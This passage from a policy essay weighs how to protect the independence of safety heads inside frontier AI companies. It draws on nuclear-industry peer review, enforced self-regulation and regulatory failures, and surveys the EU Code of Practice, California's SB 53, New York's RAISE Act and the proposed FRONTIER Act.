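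At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer reviewers understood the problem well before the plant was shut down, but the owner made large changes only after losing permission to run it. INPO had criticised the plant's operation for years, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and the top executives soon left.

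Rees's evidence has no comparison group, because every American nuclear operator joined INPO and answered to the NRC. Plants ran more reliably during the 1980s, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from either body.

The nuclear power industry was also unusually suited to peer review because most electricity companies then had regional monopolies, so an operator could show its mistakes to another without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Their association, the Frontier Model Forum, shares safety research but doesn't inspect and grade its members. An AI version of INPO would probably need full-time inspectors who don't work for a competitor.

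### Enforced self-regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a middle way, enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A company writes safety rules to suit its own business, and a regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff check that everyone follows the rules. If management overrules them, the head of compliance must tell the regulator. The regulator mostly checks whether the compliance staff are doing their job, and it can prosecute the company for breaking its own rules.

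This would suit AI because companies know their own models better than any official does and can rewrite a rule faster than a legislature can. It would also give the safety head a legal reason to report being overruled. Britain's nuclear sites already have a similar duty to tell the regulator when they reject their safety committee's advice.

The approach also has drawbacks. A regulator has to read a different set of rules for each company, and companies will try to write rules they can easily meet. Officials who work closely with an industry may also start to adopt its point of view. As a remedy, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups a place in the process and access to the same information as the regulator. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, likewise preferred a three-sided arrangement to letting the chemical industry run Responsible Care alone.

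### Regulated companies that failed anyway

An outside regulator is not enough to keep internal oversight independent. The NRC licensed the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where safety engineers agreed to postpone work that would have let staff see the damage to the reactor. Boeing pressured employees who were acting for the FAA. Silicon Valley Bank went months without a chief risk officer while supervisors had dozens of open findings against it.

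In each case the company met many of its formal duties while the safety staff lost influence. Regulators can easily check whether a safety post exists, but they struggle to check whether anyone listens to the person in it. Managers can also come to treat the rules as the most they need to do, as Davis-Besse's managers did.

Governments can withdraw outside oversight as well. The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, without a statute, to investigate major hacking incidents. The administration dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of American telephone networks. *Congress moves at tech pace* contrasts it with the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress established by law and which has lasted about sixty years. The first step of the sceptic's argument therefore applies to regulators too, and a company's own charter may sometimes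 outlast a regulator.

### What the law requires inside AI companies

Existing laws and bills do much more to make AI companies describe their internal oversight than to protect the people who carry it out.

| Rule | What the company must have | What the safety head gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Named people responsible for risk, enough resources for them, and assurance to the board | Resources and some independence, but no fixed term or limit on removal |
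| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers internal governance, and an anonymous reporting channel | Protection from retaliation for reporting serious dangers |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework similar to California's | No specific protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (not yet law) | A published framework, a yearly audit and, at the largest companies, a licensed outside verifier | No specific protection |

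Commitment 8 comes closest to requiring a functioning safety office. Companies that sign the code promise to give the people responsible for managing severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code also lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk, including enough independence for those who assess it and no retaliation against workers who take concerns to the authorities. These signs are only examples, so a company could argue that it meets the commitment in some other way.

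Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce severe risks apply to companies whether or not they sign, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, more than the $500 million gain in the example of the two rivals.

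SB 53 gives individuals the strongest protection. Its retaliation rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a safety head. The rules protect warnings given to a boss as well as to the authorities. An employee who sues must show that the warning contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the warning. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

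In the imagined dispute over a biological-weapons filter, the safety head could therefore warn the chief executive in writing and have a good case if the company fired them for it. This protection applies only if the danger is catastrophic, which in California means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law would not delay the launch. It also doesn't require a company to have a safety head, so a company could leave the post empty without breaking any rule, unless its own framework had promised to fill it.

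### The federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with a section on protecting whistleblowers. The bill would also have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The following month they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. It kept the audits but dropped the whistleblower section. The bill would let employees report incidents to the government confidentially but would not protect them from being fired for doing so.

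Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the number of such companies at about five. The process would run like this:

- The verifier examines the company's safety framework, governance and safeguards, with access on request to records, systems and staff.
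- At least every six months it reports to the company and the government at the same moment, so executives can't edit the report first.
- The company has 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
- If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model.

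This could give a safety head outside support, because verifiers could ask to interview the safety head. The separate yearly audit would have to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. An auditor could report that the safety head has no budget or never meets the directors, and the company would have to publish that report, with redactions. However, the bill doesn't say how much power these senior personnel must have.

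The timetable would be too slow for a dispute that arose ten days before launch. A verifier that changed its mind about a company's safeguards would have seven days to report it, and the company would then have seven more to reply. Unless the danger was imminent and catastrophic, the model could be on sale before the verifier gave its opinion.

The company would choose and pay its verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be agreeable. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. This would reward honesty, but a cautious verifier might protect itself by recommending dozens of fixes, making it hard for executives to tell which ones mattered. Verifiers would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

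The bill would put a new under secretary in charge of the office, whom the Commerce Secretary could appoint and dismiss at will. The regulator backing companies' safety heads would therefore have no more job security than many of them do. The bill also provides no money for the office.

The bill would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. California's protection against retaliation might survive, because it falls outside those three subjects, but a company could dispute that in court.

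None of this is settled. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service).

### What the companies say, and the case against regulation

Anthropic agrees with much of the sceptical argument. Its policy includes recommendations for the whole industry that the company says it cannot commit to following alone. It thinks the best way to implement them is likely "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide whether each developer's case for safety was adequate. Until then, auditors and standards bodies might enforce voluntary rules.

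OpenAI published its own proposal in June 2026, which Khan (2026) examined in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI wrote that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments" and supported yearly audits that would cover governance. A government body would test models before release but could not block their release, and a company could release a model if the tests ran late. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail testing.

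Both companies have an interest in the answer. OpenAI wants one federal law to replace state laws, and established companies can afford auditors more easily than new ones. Khan compares the audit and testing requirements to a tollbooth for start-ups trying to join the leading developers. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by requiring outside verifiers only for the largest companies.

Opponents of regulation have stronger objections than cost. There is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers, such as loss of control over an AI, and a regulator that can't measure a danger tends to count documents instead. Governments also struggle to hire people who could do better. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, although she favours independent testing funded outside the industry. Companies also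 object to the bills' "aggressive auditing regime" and to sharing sensitive data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The objection to sharing data has some merit, because each outsider with access to a model's secrets is another person a thief could target.

A regulator could also misuse its power. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, who might suspend a company's model because the company had displeased the White House. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by requiring written reasons, limiting provisional orders to 45 days and providing a quick hearing at which the government must justify its order. Even so, a company might lose a month of sales before it won its case.

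Most of these objections apply to officials who judge whether a model is safe, and much less to rules that protect the safety head. An official needs no expertise in biology to check that a company reported the safety head's dismissal within ten days, gave written reasons and let the directors hear from the person it dismissed. Such a rule would reveal few secrets and cost almost nothing. Congress could pass it while researchers are still working out how to measure the dangers.
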